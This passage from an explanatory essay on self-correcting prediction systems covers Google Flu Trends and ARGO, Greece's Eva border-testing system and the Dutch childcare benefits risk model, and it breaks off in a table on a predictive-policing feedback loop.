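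The political scientist David Lazer and three colleagues published the best-known diagnosis in 2014. They began with overfitting, which means fitting a model to chance patterns in past data. Google had searched 50 million queries for matches to 1,152 data points. If one unrelated query in 100,000 matched by luck, there would still be 500 false matches. Lazer and colleagues called the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector". Google's engineers had removed queries about high school basketball by hand, because the basketball season coincides with the flu season.

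Overfitting explains the model's error in 2009 better than it explains two years of overestimates. Lazer and colleagues blamed the overestimates mostly on changes to Google's search engine. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting additional search terms, and in February 2012 that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as "fever" or "cough". Both changes could lead healthy or mildly ill people to make more flu-related searches. The evidence is circumstantial. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the model's errors. The errors lasted more than two years, which is hard to square with the usual explanation that alarming news stories had sent healthy people to Google.

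Their last criticism, the most important for self-correction, was that Google's errors could be predicted from its earlier ones, and that the official data needed to measure them were already public. If Google estimated 5% for a week in which the CDC later reported 3%, and its next estimate was 6%, a crude correction would subtract the two-point error and give 4%. Lazer and colleagues built a more careful version that combined Google's estimates, their recent errors, older CDC figures and the time of year. Its average error was 0.232 percentage points, compared with 0.486 for Google alone and 0.311 for a model using only the older CDC figures and the time of year. The researchers argued that with the combined method, Google Flu Trends "could have largely healed itself".

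The comparison supports the claim, although nobody had run the combined model live. In the same comparison, adding the searches to the official-data model cut its error by a quarter, so they were worth keeping. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* tested a different model, with constantly updated weights, and likewise found that Google's data reduced the average error by 16.0% to 52.7%, depending on the length of the training period.

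Kandula and Shaman tested the idea again with data closer to what forecasters would have had at the time. They corrected each Google estimate with a standard machine-learning method, using the previous three weeks of Google's estimates and the CDC's figures. Outside the 2012–13 season, the correction reduced the mean squared error by 44%. In 2012–13, the error fell from 5.753 to 0.617, a reduction of 89% (the abstract gives 80%). A routine correction would therefore have removed most of the 2012–13 error that made Google Flu Trends notorious.

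Kandula and Shaman also think critics judged the service too harshly, because the CDC's first releases contain errors too. Outside 2012–13, Google's mean squared error was about 2.5 times that of the first releases. The researchers say their corrected estimates were more accurate than the first releases, but this looks doubtful because the error they compare against, 0.301, seems to belong to a one-week-ahead forecast based on official data. Their table for the first releases gives an error of 0.143.

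### How ARGO works

ARGO stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data". Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, describe it as "self-correcting". Its formula is

*y*ₜ = μ + α₁*y*ₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₂*y*ₜ₋₅₂ + β₁*X*₁,ₜ + … + β₁₀₀*X*₁₀₀,ₜ + error.

Here *y*ₜ is the CDC's percentage for week *t*, on the log-odds scale. The α terms use the official figures from each of the previous 52 weeks, which include last week's level and the level at the same time last year. Each *X* is the logarithm of the current week's search volume for one of 100 terms. Google's model combined all its queries into a single number, but ARGO gives each term its own weight, β, and can reduce one term's weight without changing the others.

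Every week, ARGO estimates all these weights again from the latest 104 weeks of data. It drops the oldest week and adds the newest, so search habits from three years ago have no influence on the weights. But this leaves 153 unknown numbers and only 104 weeks to estimate them from. An ordinary regression could match the past perfectly in infinitely many ways, and most of them would predict badly. ARGO therefore chooses the weights that minimise

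sum of squared errors + λ(|α₁| + … + |α₅₂| + |β₁| + … + |β₁₀₀|).

The second part is a penalty on large weights, and λ sets its strength. A simplified case with one weight, *b*, shows how the penalty removes useless terms. If the best fit to the past data alone were *b* = 0.15, the model would minimise (*b* − 0.15)² + 0.4|*b*|. The minimum is at exactly *b* = 0, so the term drops out. If the best fit were 0.3, the term would stay with a weight of 0.1. A penalty on the square of the weight, 0.4*b*², would shrink 0.15 to about 0.11 without removing the term.

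The choice of penalty made a large difference in early tests. Yang reports in *Supporting Information*, the technical appendix, that ARGO's error on data from 2007 to 2009 was 0.644 times the error from repeating last week's official figure. With a squared penalty, it was 1.165 times, which was worse than repeating the figure. ARGO kept 14 of its 100 search terms in an average week. Its original list contained phrases such as "march vacation" and "basketball standings". ARGO often gave these a weight of zero, automatically excluding the kind of term that Google's engineers had removed by hand.

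ARGO does not correct its own list of search terms. Yang and colleagues chose the 100 terms with a Google tool, first using data up to March 2009 and again using data up to May 2010. They then left the second list unchanged so that they could compare ARGO fairly with Google's model. If people started using a new phrase for flu, ARGO could not add it to the list without human help.

### What happened in May 2009

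In the week ending 2 May 2009, as swine flu began to spread, ARGO's estimate was too low. Flu normally fades in late spring, so the terms based on past flu levels pulled the estimate towards the usual level. The following week, ARGO moved some weight from past flu levels to searches, and the estimate improved. This is self-correction in the full sense, because an outside measurement showed the error and a built-in procedure reduced it.

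One new week can change the weights substantially, even though it is less than 1% of the training data, because the fit minimises squared errors. An error five times the usual size counts as much as 25 ordinary weeks. ARGO also uses last week's official figure directly in the next estimate, through α₁, so part of the recovery would have happened even if no weight had changed. A slow change in search habits produces no such large errors, and ARGO would probably take months to adjust to it.

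The table gives each method's root-mean-square error divided by the error from repeating last week's official figure. A value above 1 means the method did worse than repetition.

| Period | ARGO | Google Flu Trends | Google plus three weeks of official figures | Three weeks of official figures alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2009 to July 2015 | 0.608 | 2.216 | 0.912 | 0.957 |
| Pandemic, March to December 2009 | 0.640 | 0.773 | 0.580 | 0.813 |
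| 2011–12 season | 0.807 | 3.023 | 1.382 | 1.051 |
| 2012–13 season | 0.687 | 4.451 | 1.279 | 1.191 |
| 2014–15 season | 0.438 | 0.700 | 0.906 | 0.928 |

Over the whole period, estimates that repeated last week's figure had a typical error of 0.348 percentage points. ARGO's typical error was therefore about 0.21 points, and Google's was about 0.77.

ARGO was not always the most accurate model. During the pandemic, the simpler combination of Google's estimates with three weeks of official figures had a smaller error, though Google may have fitted its estimates partly to data from the same period. ARGO also tracked weekly changes poorly in the 2011–12 season. The correlation between its weekly changes and the real ones was 0.29, compared with 0.48 for Google Flu Trends. In 2012–13, a surge in searches caused errors in every search-based model that Yang and colleagues compared. ARGO missed the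 peak of the season by one week, while an earlier adaptive model missed it by two and Google Flu Trends by about four.

Yang and colleagues got all these results by running ARGO on past data as if each week were the present. They repeated the test with the CDC's original, unrevised figures. ARGO's relative error was then 0.565 and Google's was 2.003. These ratios are slightly better only because the baseline, which repeats a CDC figure, is less accurate when that figure is unrevised. ARGO's error in percentage points hardly changed. The test suggests that ARGO can tolerate the ordinary flaws in the CDC's first releases. Yang and colleagues expect ARGO to recover quickly if Google changes its search engine again, but they did not test such a change separately.

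### A rule with no parameters

In *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) asked whether a complicated model was needed at all. Their "recency heuristic" predicts that this week's percentage of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. From March 2007 to August 2015, its average error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends. When they used the CDC's first releases instead of its final figures, the errors were 0.27 and 0.42. The CDC publishes last week's figure on Friday, so the heuristic's prediction for the current week was ready a day before Google's final one.

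The rule clearly beat Google Flu Trends, but Katsikopoulos and colleagues did not test ARGO. Their rule is the baseline in the table above, and ARGO's error was 39% smaller than that baseline's over a largely overlapping period.

The rule's strength is that it uses only the last observation. Suppose that flu-related visits jump from around 2% to around 4% and stay there. The rule is wrong by about two points in the first week, and after that its predictions centre on the new level. A model fitted to years of data around 2% may keep predicting too low. Castle, in *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, doubts that simplicity itself makes forecasts more accurate. She credits adaptability instead, the ability to capture changes in the process that generates the data, which complex models can also have. ARGO illustrates her point, since it has 153 parameters and still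 recovered within a week.

In *Reply to commentaries on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"* (2022), Katsikopoulos and colleagues agree that the right model depends on the situation. Adding the most recent trend to their rule reduced its average error only slightly. They also cite a result from Austria, where a simple rule based on the past week's trends predicted COVID-19 cases better than the government's expert advisers, who combined several epidemic models.

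### When the official figures stop or mislead

ARGO and the recency rule both depend on a trusted official figure every week. ARGO cannot order flu tests, unlike Eva, a Greek border-screening system that gathered its own test results. If the CDC stops publishing, the recency rule can only repeat the last known number. ARGO still receives new search data, but it no longer has last week's official figure to use in its formula or to check its estimate against.

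An operator could fill the gap with ARGO's own estimates, but then errors would build up. Take a simplified model that adds 80% of last week's official figure to 20% of a reading from searches. The true level is 2%, and a frightening news story pushes the search reading up to 4%. With official data, the model estimates 2.4% every week. Without them, it has to use its own previous estimate in place of the official figure:

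| Week without official data | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate | 2.4% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.3% | 3.5% |

By week 6 the error has grown from 0.4 points to 1.5. Retraining would not help, because the model would be fitted to its own estimates, which would already match its predictions.

The United States had a gap of about this length in 2025. When the federal government shut down at the start of October, the CDC stopped releasing its data on respiratory illness, and the government furloughed many of the staff who track it, according to WTOP's *CDC data blackout during shutdown raising flu season concerns* (2025). The last weekly flu report before the gap covered the week ending 20 September, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Experts concerned about limited disease surveillance heading into virus season*. The CDC updated its flu pages again in mid-November,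 according to Axios' *Health data staggers back post-shutdown* (2025), after missing about six weekly releases. The health department told Axios that the delays were just a normal part of restarting after a shutdown.

This kind of failure was foreseeable. The CDC had also suspended its weekly flu report during the shutdown of October 2013, as CIDRAP reported in *Suspension of CDC flu tracking raises concern* (2013). Healthbeat's *Urgent CDC data and analyses on influenza and bird flu go missing* (2025) described delayed CDC analyses during a severe flu season in February 2025, when no shutdown was in progress.

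Some substitutes existed in autumn 2025. Texas continued to run its own surveillance for most measures, a state spokesperson told News From The States, and the pharmacy chain Walgreens launched a flu and COVID-19 tracker. Such sources could give people a rough picture, but they are less useful for correcting ARGO. ARGO learns from one particular national percentage, so someone would first have to work out how a state's or a pharmacy's numbers relate to that percentage.

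The labels were late but not lost. The CDC's website now has a *Weekly US Influenza Surveillance Report* (2025) for the week ending 4 October and another report for the week ending 25 October. After the shutdown, a model like ARGO could use these figures to correct its weights, but it could not correct the estimates that doctors would already have relied on.

COVID-19 created a problem that timely CDC data does not solve. The CDC counts flu-like illness by symptoms, without requiring a virus test, and COVID-19 can cause the same symptoms. If a clinic sees fewer flu patients and more COVID-19 patients, it may report the same percentage of visits for flu-like illness as before. Searches for "fever" may also follow that percentage closely, so ARGO would keep the term and its estimates would look accurate. ARGO would then estimate flu-like illness correctly but misjudge flu, and retraining on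 the same percentage could not reveal the error. Detecting it requires laboratory results, which the CDC reports separately.

The 2025 gap came when flu activity was low, according to both of the CDC's October reports, so repeating the last figure from September might have done little harm for a few weeks. That approach would fail quickly in a gap that began just before the winter peak.

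## Greece's adaptive border testing in 2020

Eva, the system that chose which travellers Greece tested for COVID-19 in 2020, received a label within two days from every test it ordered, whereas ARGO could learn only from the weekly figure that the CDC published. But Eva got no labels for the travellers it left untested, so it was open to a feedback loop, which its designers addressed through exploration.

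Greece reopened to tourists on 1 July 2020 with far fewer tests than visitors. Kimon Drakopoulos, a Greek data scientist at the University of Southern California, had emailed the prime minister offering advice and got a reply within hours, according to a Nature editorial excerpted in The Living Library's *Greece used AI to curb COVID*. He and Hamsa Bastani of the University of Pennsylvania built the border-testing system Eva with several colleagues, including epidemiologists from the government's COVID-19 task force. Eva ran at all 40 Greek points of entry from 6 August to 1 November. Their paper, *Efficient and Targeted COVID-19 Border Testing via Reinforcement Learning*, reports that in August and September Eva processed about 41,830 household forms a day, and that Greece tested about 17% of arriving households.

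### The daily loop

Eva worked in a cycle:

1. At least 24 hours before arrival, each household filed a form giving its country and region of origin, the age group and gender of the person filling it in, and the point of entry.
2. Once a week, Eva revised its list of traveller types.
3. Every day, it estimated the prevalence of infection in each type, meaning the share of those travellers who were infected.
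4. It divided the day's tests among types and ports, picked travellers of each type at random, and sent every traveller a code for border staff to scan.
5. The selected travellers isolated themselves while a laboratory processed their samples. The results came back in 24 to 48 hours and went into the next estimates.

Eva began by treating all travellers from a country as one type. The forms distinguished about 170 countries, 17,000 regions, ten age groups and three gender options, so using every combination would have created more than 500,000 types. Eva instead ran a regression with the same kind of penalty that ARGO uses to drop useless search terms. It made a region, age group or gender a separate type only if those travellers tested positive more often than their country's rate predicted. If travellers from Madrid did, for example, Eva would split "Spain" into "Madrid" and "Spain outside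 Madrid".

Age and gender never stood out as predictors of infection that summer, probably because one person filled in the form for a whole household. *Interpretable Operations Research for High-Stakes Decisions*, a companion paper on the design by Bastani, Drakopoulos and colleagues, reports that only a handful of regions stood out. So Eva mostly grouped travelers by country.

The team also planned the laboratory network to keep the wait for test results short. Couriers collected samples twice a day, including from remote islands, and the team planned to use at most 80% of any laboratory's capacity, because a laboratory running at its limit builds up a queue.

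### Estimating prevalence from a few positives

Only about 2 in 1,000 travellers were infected, so the share of positive tests was an unreliable estimate of the infection rate for any country with few visitors. If 2 of 100 travellers from a small country test positive, the raw rate is 2%, ten times the usual level, but it rests on only two cases. On 1 September, the raw rates were so noisy that guessing zero for every country would have given a smaller average squared error.

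Eva used a method called empirical Bayes, which starts each type from a prior, an initial estimate based on similar types, and then adds that type's own results. The prior works like a set of imaginary earlier tests:

estimate = (prior positives + new positives)/(prior tests + new tests).

If the prior counts as 2 positives in 1,000 tests, adding 2 positives from 100 new tests gives 4 in 1,100, or about 0.36%. That is nearly double the prior estimate of 0.2% but still far below the 2% rate in the new tests. The prior matters less as a type accumulates data. At the same 2% rate, 1,000 new tests instead of 100 would raise the estimate to 22 in 2,000, or 1.1%, and 10,000 would raise it to about 1.8%.

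The method is "empirical" because the prior also comes from the data. Its average is the mean positive rate across types in the same category of travel restriction. Its strength, measured in imaginary tests, depends on how much the types really differ:

strength = *r*(1 − *r*)/*v* − 1,

where *r* is the average prevalence and *v* is the variance of true prevalence between types. With *r* at 0.2% and a standard deviation of 0.14 percentage points between types, the prior is worth about 1,000 tests. If the standard deviation were 0.3 points, it would be worth only about 220, and the same 2 positives in 100 would raise the estimate to 0.76%.

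Eva estimated each country's infection rate from only the latest 14 days of test results, so results from before a change in the rate dropped out of the estimate within about two weeks.

The team found gradient boosting, a popular method that combines many small decision trees, too unstable, although a more complicated model of this kind might have used the data better. They trained it on 67,154 test records, then added one positive traveller from one country and trained it again. Other countries' estimates changed by between −81% and +504%. The estimate that fell by 81% had started above 3%, high enough for officials to discuss restricting travel from that country. With empirical Bayes, an extra positive raises the estimate for that traveller's type and, when there are many types, does not lower any other.

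### Spending tests on uncertain travellers

Suppose countries A and B each send 5,000 travellers a day, and the border can test 5,000 people a day. The estimated prevalence is 0.4% for A and 0.2% for B. A rule that always tests the riskiest travellers will test everyone from A and nobody from B. If prevalence in B then jumps to 2%, 100 infected people a day will enter from B, and the test results will not reveal the increase.

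Mathematicians call this kind of choice a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines while paying for every pull. The gambler has to balance earning money now on the machine with the best record against trying the others for information that may earn more later. Methods for striking this balance are part of reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its own actions.

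Eva balanced them with an index for each type, based on one that Eli Gutin and Vivek Farias proposed in 2016. The index λ is the prevalence at which a perfectly known type would be equally worth testing. In its simplest form it solves

λ = (1 − γ) × estimated prevalence + γ × average of max(*p*, λ),

where *p* runs over the plausible values of the type's true prevalence, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight given to future tests. The maximum appears because, once the truth is known, later tests can go to whichever type is riskier. The index is called "optimistic" because it assumes that a single test will reveal the truth.

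If γ = 0.9 and type A is known to have a prevalence of 0.3%, A's index is 0.3%. Type B has a four-in-five chance of a 0.1% prevalence and a one-in-five chance of a 0.9% prevalence, so its estimated prevalence is 0.26%. B's index is 0.67%, so B gets the next test even though its estimated prevalence is lower than A's.

#### Tests still in the laboratory

The textbook procedure is to test the type with the highest index, update the index with the result, and repeat. But Eva had to assign more than 5,000 tests at the start of each day, while up to two days of earlier results were still outstanding. The indices would not have changed without new results, so one uncertain type could have received thousands of tests when a few hundred would have been enough.

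The team solved this by counting each assigned test as if its average result had already arrived. For a type with 4 positives in 1,100 tests, each pending test adds 0.0036 of a positive and 0.9964 of a negative. The estimate stays at 0.36%, but its standard deviation falls from 0.18 percentage points to 0.13 after 1,100 pending tests. This lowers the type's index, so the next test goes to a different type.

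Bastani and colleagues compared the algorithm with and without the adjustment on the data for 1 September. Without it, the algorithm would have tested over half the travellers from a country with 0.54 infections per 1,000 and only about 30% of those from a country with 2.89. With the adjustment, it tested nearly everyone from the riskier country and very few from the safer one.

#### How much exploration Eva did

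Past results can make an estimate look more certain than it is when prevalence is changing fast. Eva therefore cut the weight of its evidence before each day's allocation, typically to between a tenth and a half. The team occasionally adjusted this fraction so that every type with enough arrivals got at least 500 tests every 14 days.

At that minimum, country B in the example would get about 36 tests a day. In the week after its prevalence jumped to 2%, about 5 of its 250 tests would be positive, compared with the usual 0.5. With a prior of 2 in 1,000 and the previous week's results, B's estimate would rise to about 0.5%, above A's, and most tests would move to B once the laboratories reported. Before the jump, using those tests on B instead of A would have meant missing about two infections from A every two weeks and finding about one from B, a net loss of one.

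The team describes 500 tests as roughly enough to distinguish a prevalence of 0.5% from 0.1% with high probability, which seems generous. On average, 500 tests would find 2.5 positives at the higher prevalence and 0.5 at the lower. A rule that flagged any traveler type with two or more positives would correctly flag the riskier type about 71% of the time and wrongly flag the safer one about 9% of the time. The 500-test minimum was therefore better suited to detecting large jumps in prevalence than small ones.

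From late August, about 40% of tests went to travellers whom a rule based only on estimated risk would have skipped. The average estimated prevalence among those tested was about 20% lower than under such a rule, so most of the exploration went to medium-risk types of traveller. The 20% figure overstates the loss from exploring, since the rule in the comparison used estimates that exploration had kept up to date. Some Greek officials at first considered these tests wasteful. The team showed them charts with error bars, on which a type with a modest estimated prevalence could still have a dangerously high upper limit.

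### How many infections Eva found

Bastani and colleagues used inverse propensity weighting to estimate what other policies would have found, because nobody ran a randomised trial in which some ports used Eva and others did not. This method scales each observed result by how likely the other policy was to produce it, relative to the policy in use.

For example, suppose 10,000 travellers are of a risky type and 90,000 are of a safer one. Eva tests 80% of the first group and finds 80 infections, then tests 10% of the second and finds 9. Random testing with the same 17,000 tests would cover 17% of each group. On average, it would find 80 × 17/80 = 17 infections in the first and 9 × 17/10 = 15.3 in the second, a total of about 32 compared with Eva's 89.

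The calculation works because Eva chose travellers at random within each type, so the travellers it tested represent the rest of their type. It also requires that Eva tested every type at least sometimes, because without any tests of the safer group there would be no result to scale up. The exploration that helped Eva learn therefore also made this evaluation possible.

The table shows the share of Eva's infections that each alternative would have found, with standard errors. Three of the alternatives assign tests in proportion to published figures for the traveller's country.

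| Alternative policy | August–September | Eva's advantage | October | Eva's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 54.1% ± 8.7 | 1.85 times | 73.4% ± 11.0 | 1.36 times |
| Reported cases per head | 69.0% ± 9.4 | 1.45 times | 91.5% ± 11.7 | 1.09 times |
| Reported deaths per head | 72.7% ± 10.6 | 1.37 times | 88.8% ± 10.5 | 1.13 times |
| Share of the country's tests that were positive | 79.7% ± 9.3 | 1.25 times | 87.1% ± 10.4 | 1.14 times |

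The peak-season differences are more than twice their standard errors, which the team calculated on pessimistic assumptions. In October, the advantage over the public-data rules was about one standard error, so it could be due to chance. Eva found an average of 1.85 times as many infections as random testing over the peak season. Press reports often said two to four times, a range the paper gives as an upper figure for peak travel.

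These figures count infected travellers found at the border and do not measure how much Eva slowed the epidemic inside Greece, which went back into lockdown as the system's use ended. Eva's designers also evaluated it themselves, using detailed data that privacy law keeps from the public, although they released an aggregated version. The Nature editorial listed independent verification of the system's accuracy as one of the challenges.

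#### Why the advantage shrank in October

Greece tested 18.4% of travellers in peak season and 31.0% in October, when fewer people arrived. Targeting is worth less when tests are plentiful, because the extra tests go to lower-risk people. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 travellers belong to a type with a prevalence of 1%, and the rest to a type with 0.1%, so there are 19 infections in all:

| Tests | Found with perfect targeting | Found at random | Ratio |
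|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.9 | 5.3 |
| 5,000 | 14 | 9.5 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 19 | 19 | 1 |

#### Why public case counts did worse

Eva and the public-data rules both sorted travellers mainly by country, so the gap between them came from the quality of the data. In a Nature commentary, which Low (2021) reposted as *Greek AI 2 to 4 Times More Accurate At Asymptomatic Travellers*, Ziad Obermeyer criticises other countries' border rules for relying on flawed national statistics and for ignoring differences between people from the same country. The Greek results support the first criticism well, but the second also applies to Eva because it split only a few countries into regions.

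National figures mostly covered people with symptoms, while travelers to Greece were younger than average and felt well. Bastani and colleagues tried to predict from two weeks of public data whether Eva would estimate a country's prevalence at above 0.5%. They scored each model by the chance that it would rank a high-risk case above a low-risk one, where guessing gives 0.5. Four models scored between 0.504 and 0.523, and a fifth, which could also learn country-specific effects, scored 0.622. The test treated Eva's estimates as the truth, so errors in those estimates may explain some of the models' poor performance.

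Public case counts also lagged behind Eva's estimates, most often by about nine days, with a range of one to sixteen. This lag is the study's closest measure of how quickly Eva detected a change. In the months before launch, 51% of the daily testing figures in the public data were missing or undefined, and in late May Spain reported a large negative number of deaths to correct an earlier total. A system that learned from these data would have needed a way to recognise corrupted entries.

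### Restrictions on whole countries

Eva assigned tests without human approval, although border agents tested 0.6% of arrivals on their own initiative. People decided whether to restrict travel from whole countries. When Eva estimated a country's prevalence at above about 0.5%, the task force typically discussed "grey-listing" it, which meant requiring travellers from there to bring a negative test result. The prime minister's office reviewed and authorised each decision. The designers could in principle have set an automatic cut-off, but officials found it hard to say how many lost visitors one avoided infection was worth, and they wanted room to consider other factors.

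Greece grey-listed ten countries that summer, three of them shortly before Eva's full launch. A week after a listing, arrivals from the country were on average 39% lower than the team's models predicted without the listing, and prevalence among those who came was 44% lower. The team estimates that listing countries early kept out additional infected travellers equal to 6.7% of the number Eva caught in peak season. This estimate is less certain than the testing results because it depends on those models and assumes that officials using public data would have listed the same countries nine days later.

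Grey-listing was also a shock to Eva, because travellers who came with a negative test were a different group from earlier arrivals. Greece grey-listed Belgium, Spain and Sweden on 18 August. The share of exploratory tests rose sharply in mid-August as Eva gathered data on newly listed countries, then settled at about 40%.

### Privacy and discrimination

The designers met lawyers, epidemiologists and officials before deciding what the form should ask. They left out occupation, which might have predicted infection but seemed too invasive. The government held the personal data, which the researchers could not access. Obermeyer argues that European privacy law limited Eva's accuracy and so may have made it harder to protect public health. That is plausible, but the summer's data give it little support. Age and gender, which the law allowed, did not improve Eva's predictions, and occupation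 might have failed for the same reason if one person had answered for a household.

The government also combined the destinations travellers gave on the forms with Eva's risk estimates to map likely outbreaks within Greece, send out mobile testing teams and tighten local distancing rules where necessary. The Nature editorial pointed out that it is unclear how governments can obtain consent for using personal data in this way, and called for rules to be drawn up before the next emergency.

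In WBUR's *Smarter health* (2022), an interviewer asked Bastani who would stop other countries from using the same technique to reinforce discrimination at the border. She replied that checking predictions against real outcomes can reduce bias, because people often consider a group risky without evidence. This defence depends on also testing people from groups rated as safe, as Eva did, so that wrong ratings can be detected. Such errors can't be detected from enforcement data gathered only from people already under suspicion, a problem in the Dutch childcare benefits case. Even an accurate rating can burden individuals, since most travellers from a "risky" country were healthy but still had to isolate for a day or two while they waited for their results.

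### After the summer of 2020

Greece stopped using Eva once vaccines and tests became widely available, one of the researchers told The Batch (*Who Needs a Covid Test?*, 2021). The country then required every visitor to show proof of vaccination or a negative test. This fits the October results, because targeting adds little when everyone can get a test.

By June 2022, Canada and several European countries had approached the team about using Eva, according to WBUR, though each would have needed a version adapted to its own privacy and immigration rules. Bastani was also working to adapt the system to help distribute vaccines and essential medicines to community hospitals in Sierra Leone. The 2025 review *Reinforcement learning for healthcare operations management* discusses a few other uses of such methods for logistics and scarce resources during epidemics.

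## The Dutch childcare benefits risk model

From April 2013 to November 2019, the Dutch tax administration used a self-learning model to choose which benefit claims its staff should check before paying. Over roughly the same period, the administration falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Many of the model's training examples were claims it had selected itself, so it learned less about people it rated as safe than Eva, the Greek border system, did. Accounts differ on how much of the harm the model caused, because strict laws and officials' conduct also did a great deal of damage.

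### How the model chose claims

Childcare benefit covers between a third and 96% of the cost of registered childcare, depending on income, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). The tax administration's benefits office pays it in advance and calculates the exact entitlement later, so a family that has received too much must repay the excess. The office wanted the model to catch errors before they led to large debts.

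The junior minister responsible for benefits, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2021), described the model in a letter to parliament. Each month, before paying, the office ran its draft decisions on childcare and rent benefit through the model, which gave each one a risk score between 0 and 1. The average score was 0.05, and over 90% of claims scored below 0.2. Staff reviewed as many of the highest-scoring claims as they had time for. In a later letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën (2022) put the number of people reviewed from 2014 to 2019 at about 79,000, or roughly 1,100 a month across both benefits.

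The score combined a few dozen indicators. For childcare benefit these included income, existing benefit debts, the number and age of the children, whether the parent had a partner, and the distance between home and childcare centre. Staff chose most of the indicators in 2013, and the model set their weights by comparing examples of correct and incorrect claims.

Scorecards of this type usually multiply odds. If 5% of claims contain an error, the odds of an error are 1 to 19. If long distances are three times as common among incorrect claims as among correct ones, a long distance raises the odds to 3 to 19, a probability of about 14%. Four independent indicators of that strength raise the odds to 81 to 19, which gives a score of 0.81. The office in principle checked every claim that scored above 0.8, according to *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*,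 the July 2020 report by the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens.

The model was self-learning in that it was periodically retrained on thousands of claims that staff had reviewed. The first examples came mostly from earlier manual checks. Later ones included claims that the model had selected and others that the office had picked at random. Retraining gave some indicators more weight and removed others. The authority obtained eight scorecards dated from March 2016 to April 2019, at intervals of three to nine months.

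Reviewers knew neither the score nor the reason for it. They checked the claim against the law and asked the parent for documents if something looked wrong. The review delayed payment of a new claim by a month, and sometimes by several. According to the 2021 letter, the office kept paying the old amount on an existing claim and held back only the requested increase. Amnesty International describes a more severe immediate effect, the suspension of benefits.

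### The nationality indicator

One indicator recorded whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship. Dual nationals counted as Dutch, and everyone without Dutch citizenship got a higher risk score, whichever country they came from. The office said it included the indicator because a criminal gang had recently brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands to claim benefits in their names, and because staff had found more mistakes in claims by foreigners.

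The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Foreigners qualify for the benefit if they live in the Netherlands lawfully. A French parent registered with a Dutch municipality and a Ghanaian parent with a valid residence permit can both qualify, but the indicator raised both parents' scores. An indicator that combined nationality with registration or a permit would have predicted entitlement better and been less intrusive.

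Retraining eventually reduced the weight of the nationality indicator, as the model received more examples of correct claims by non-Dutch applicants. In May 2018, the scorecard still gave Dutch applicants 8 points and others −1, on a scale where more points apparently meant less risk. The office removed the indicator from the childcare model in October 2018.

This self-correction was limited and took more than five years. Retraining tests whether an input predicts errors, not whether the office may lawfully use it. If foreigners had continued to make more mistakes, perhaps because they struggled with forms in Dutch, the model would have kept the indicator.

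Removing nationality from the model may not have removed its influence either. The model also used the age of an applicant's citizen service number, which the office's documentation describes as a way to tell how long someone had been in the country. In a 2022 letter, the Staatssecretaris van Financiën acknowledged the link to nationality and reported that single people, people on low incomes and people without Dutch nationality were over-represented among those reviewed. Most of them scored high on several indicators, so changing any one indicator would probably have left them in the top group.

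### What the law and officials added

Until the end of 2019, officials applied the benefit rules so strictly that they could stop a family's benefit and reclaim everything it had received if a document was missing or if the parents had not paid a small part of their own contribution.

Suppose childcare costs €14,000 a year, the benefit covers €12,000, and the parents pay €1,800 of their €2,000 share. Under an all-or-nothing rule, the office can reclaim the full €12,000. If the benefit were instead scaled to the costs actually paid, the office would reclaim about €171. The all-or-nothing rule makes the loss 70 times larger. The risk model doesn't change that ratio, because doubling a family's chance of review would double its expected loss under either rule.

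Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters lost the right to repay in instalments if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or owed more than €3,000, because the office then recorded "deliberate intent or gross negligence" without checking. Poorer families crossed these thresholds more often because they received more benefit. The tax administration also had to recover enough money to pay for its fraud detection, which Amnesty International considers a perverse incentive.

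Some of the discrimination happened without the model. After a fraud alert concerning 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, staff searched the database and investigated all 6,047 Ghanaian applicants. Their own quick scan found no link between nationality and abuse. Some of the harm also came before the model. Chermaine Leysner, whose story opens Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022), received a demand in 2012 to repay childcare benefit going back to 2008.

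Amnesty International calls the model a "small but important" aspect of the scandal. In response to the organization's report, the government said the data protection authority had not found that officials ended anyone's benefit because of nationality. Amnesty International answered that the discrimination happened earlier, when the model selected people for review. Both statements can be true, because the model influenced whom officials reviewed, while the law and the officials determined the consequences of a fault.

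The two can't be separated completely, because the risk scores were used more widely than the ministry first admitted. In December 2021 the government told parliament that the benefits office had not used the model to investigate organised fraud. Four months later it reported that a screening team had added the scores to its assessments and could pass them on to fraud investigators.

### How selection can confirm an error

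The benefits model had selective labels, because it received outcomes only for claims that someone had reviewed. A bank has the same problem when it declines a purchase and never learns whether the purchase was legitimate.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can go wrong when software uses crime records to decide where to send patrols. It models the system as an urn with red balls for district A and black balls for district B. Each day an officer draws a ball to decide where to go, then puts it back. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes in. The mix of balls represents the system's estimate of where crime happens and also sets the chance of patrolling each district.

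If both districts have the same crime rate, the share of patrols settles at a level that depends only on the starting mix and luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every final split is equally likely. If district A's crime rate is 10% and district B's is 11%, B eventually gets all the patrols.

This takes an extremely long time in the basic urn because old findings count forever. On the average path from an equal start, B's record must grow about 2,000-fold before B gets twice as many patrols as A. A system that relies on recent data drifts much faster. In the simplified version below, the police divide 1,000 patrols each round in proportion to the crimes found in the previous round.

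| Round | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Crimes found in A | Crimes found in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 | 50 | 55 |
| 2 | 476 | 524 | 48 | 58 |
| 3 | 452 | 548 | 45 | 60 |
| 10 | 298 | 702 | 30 | 77 |
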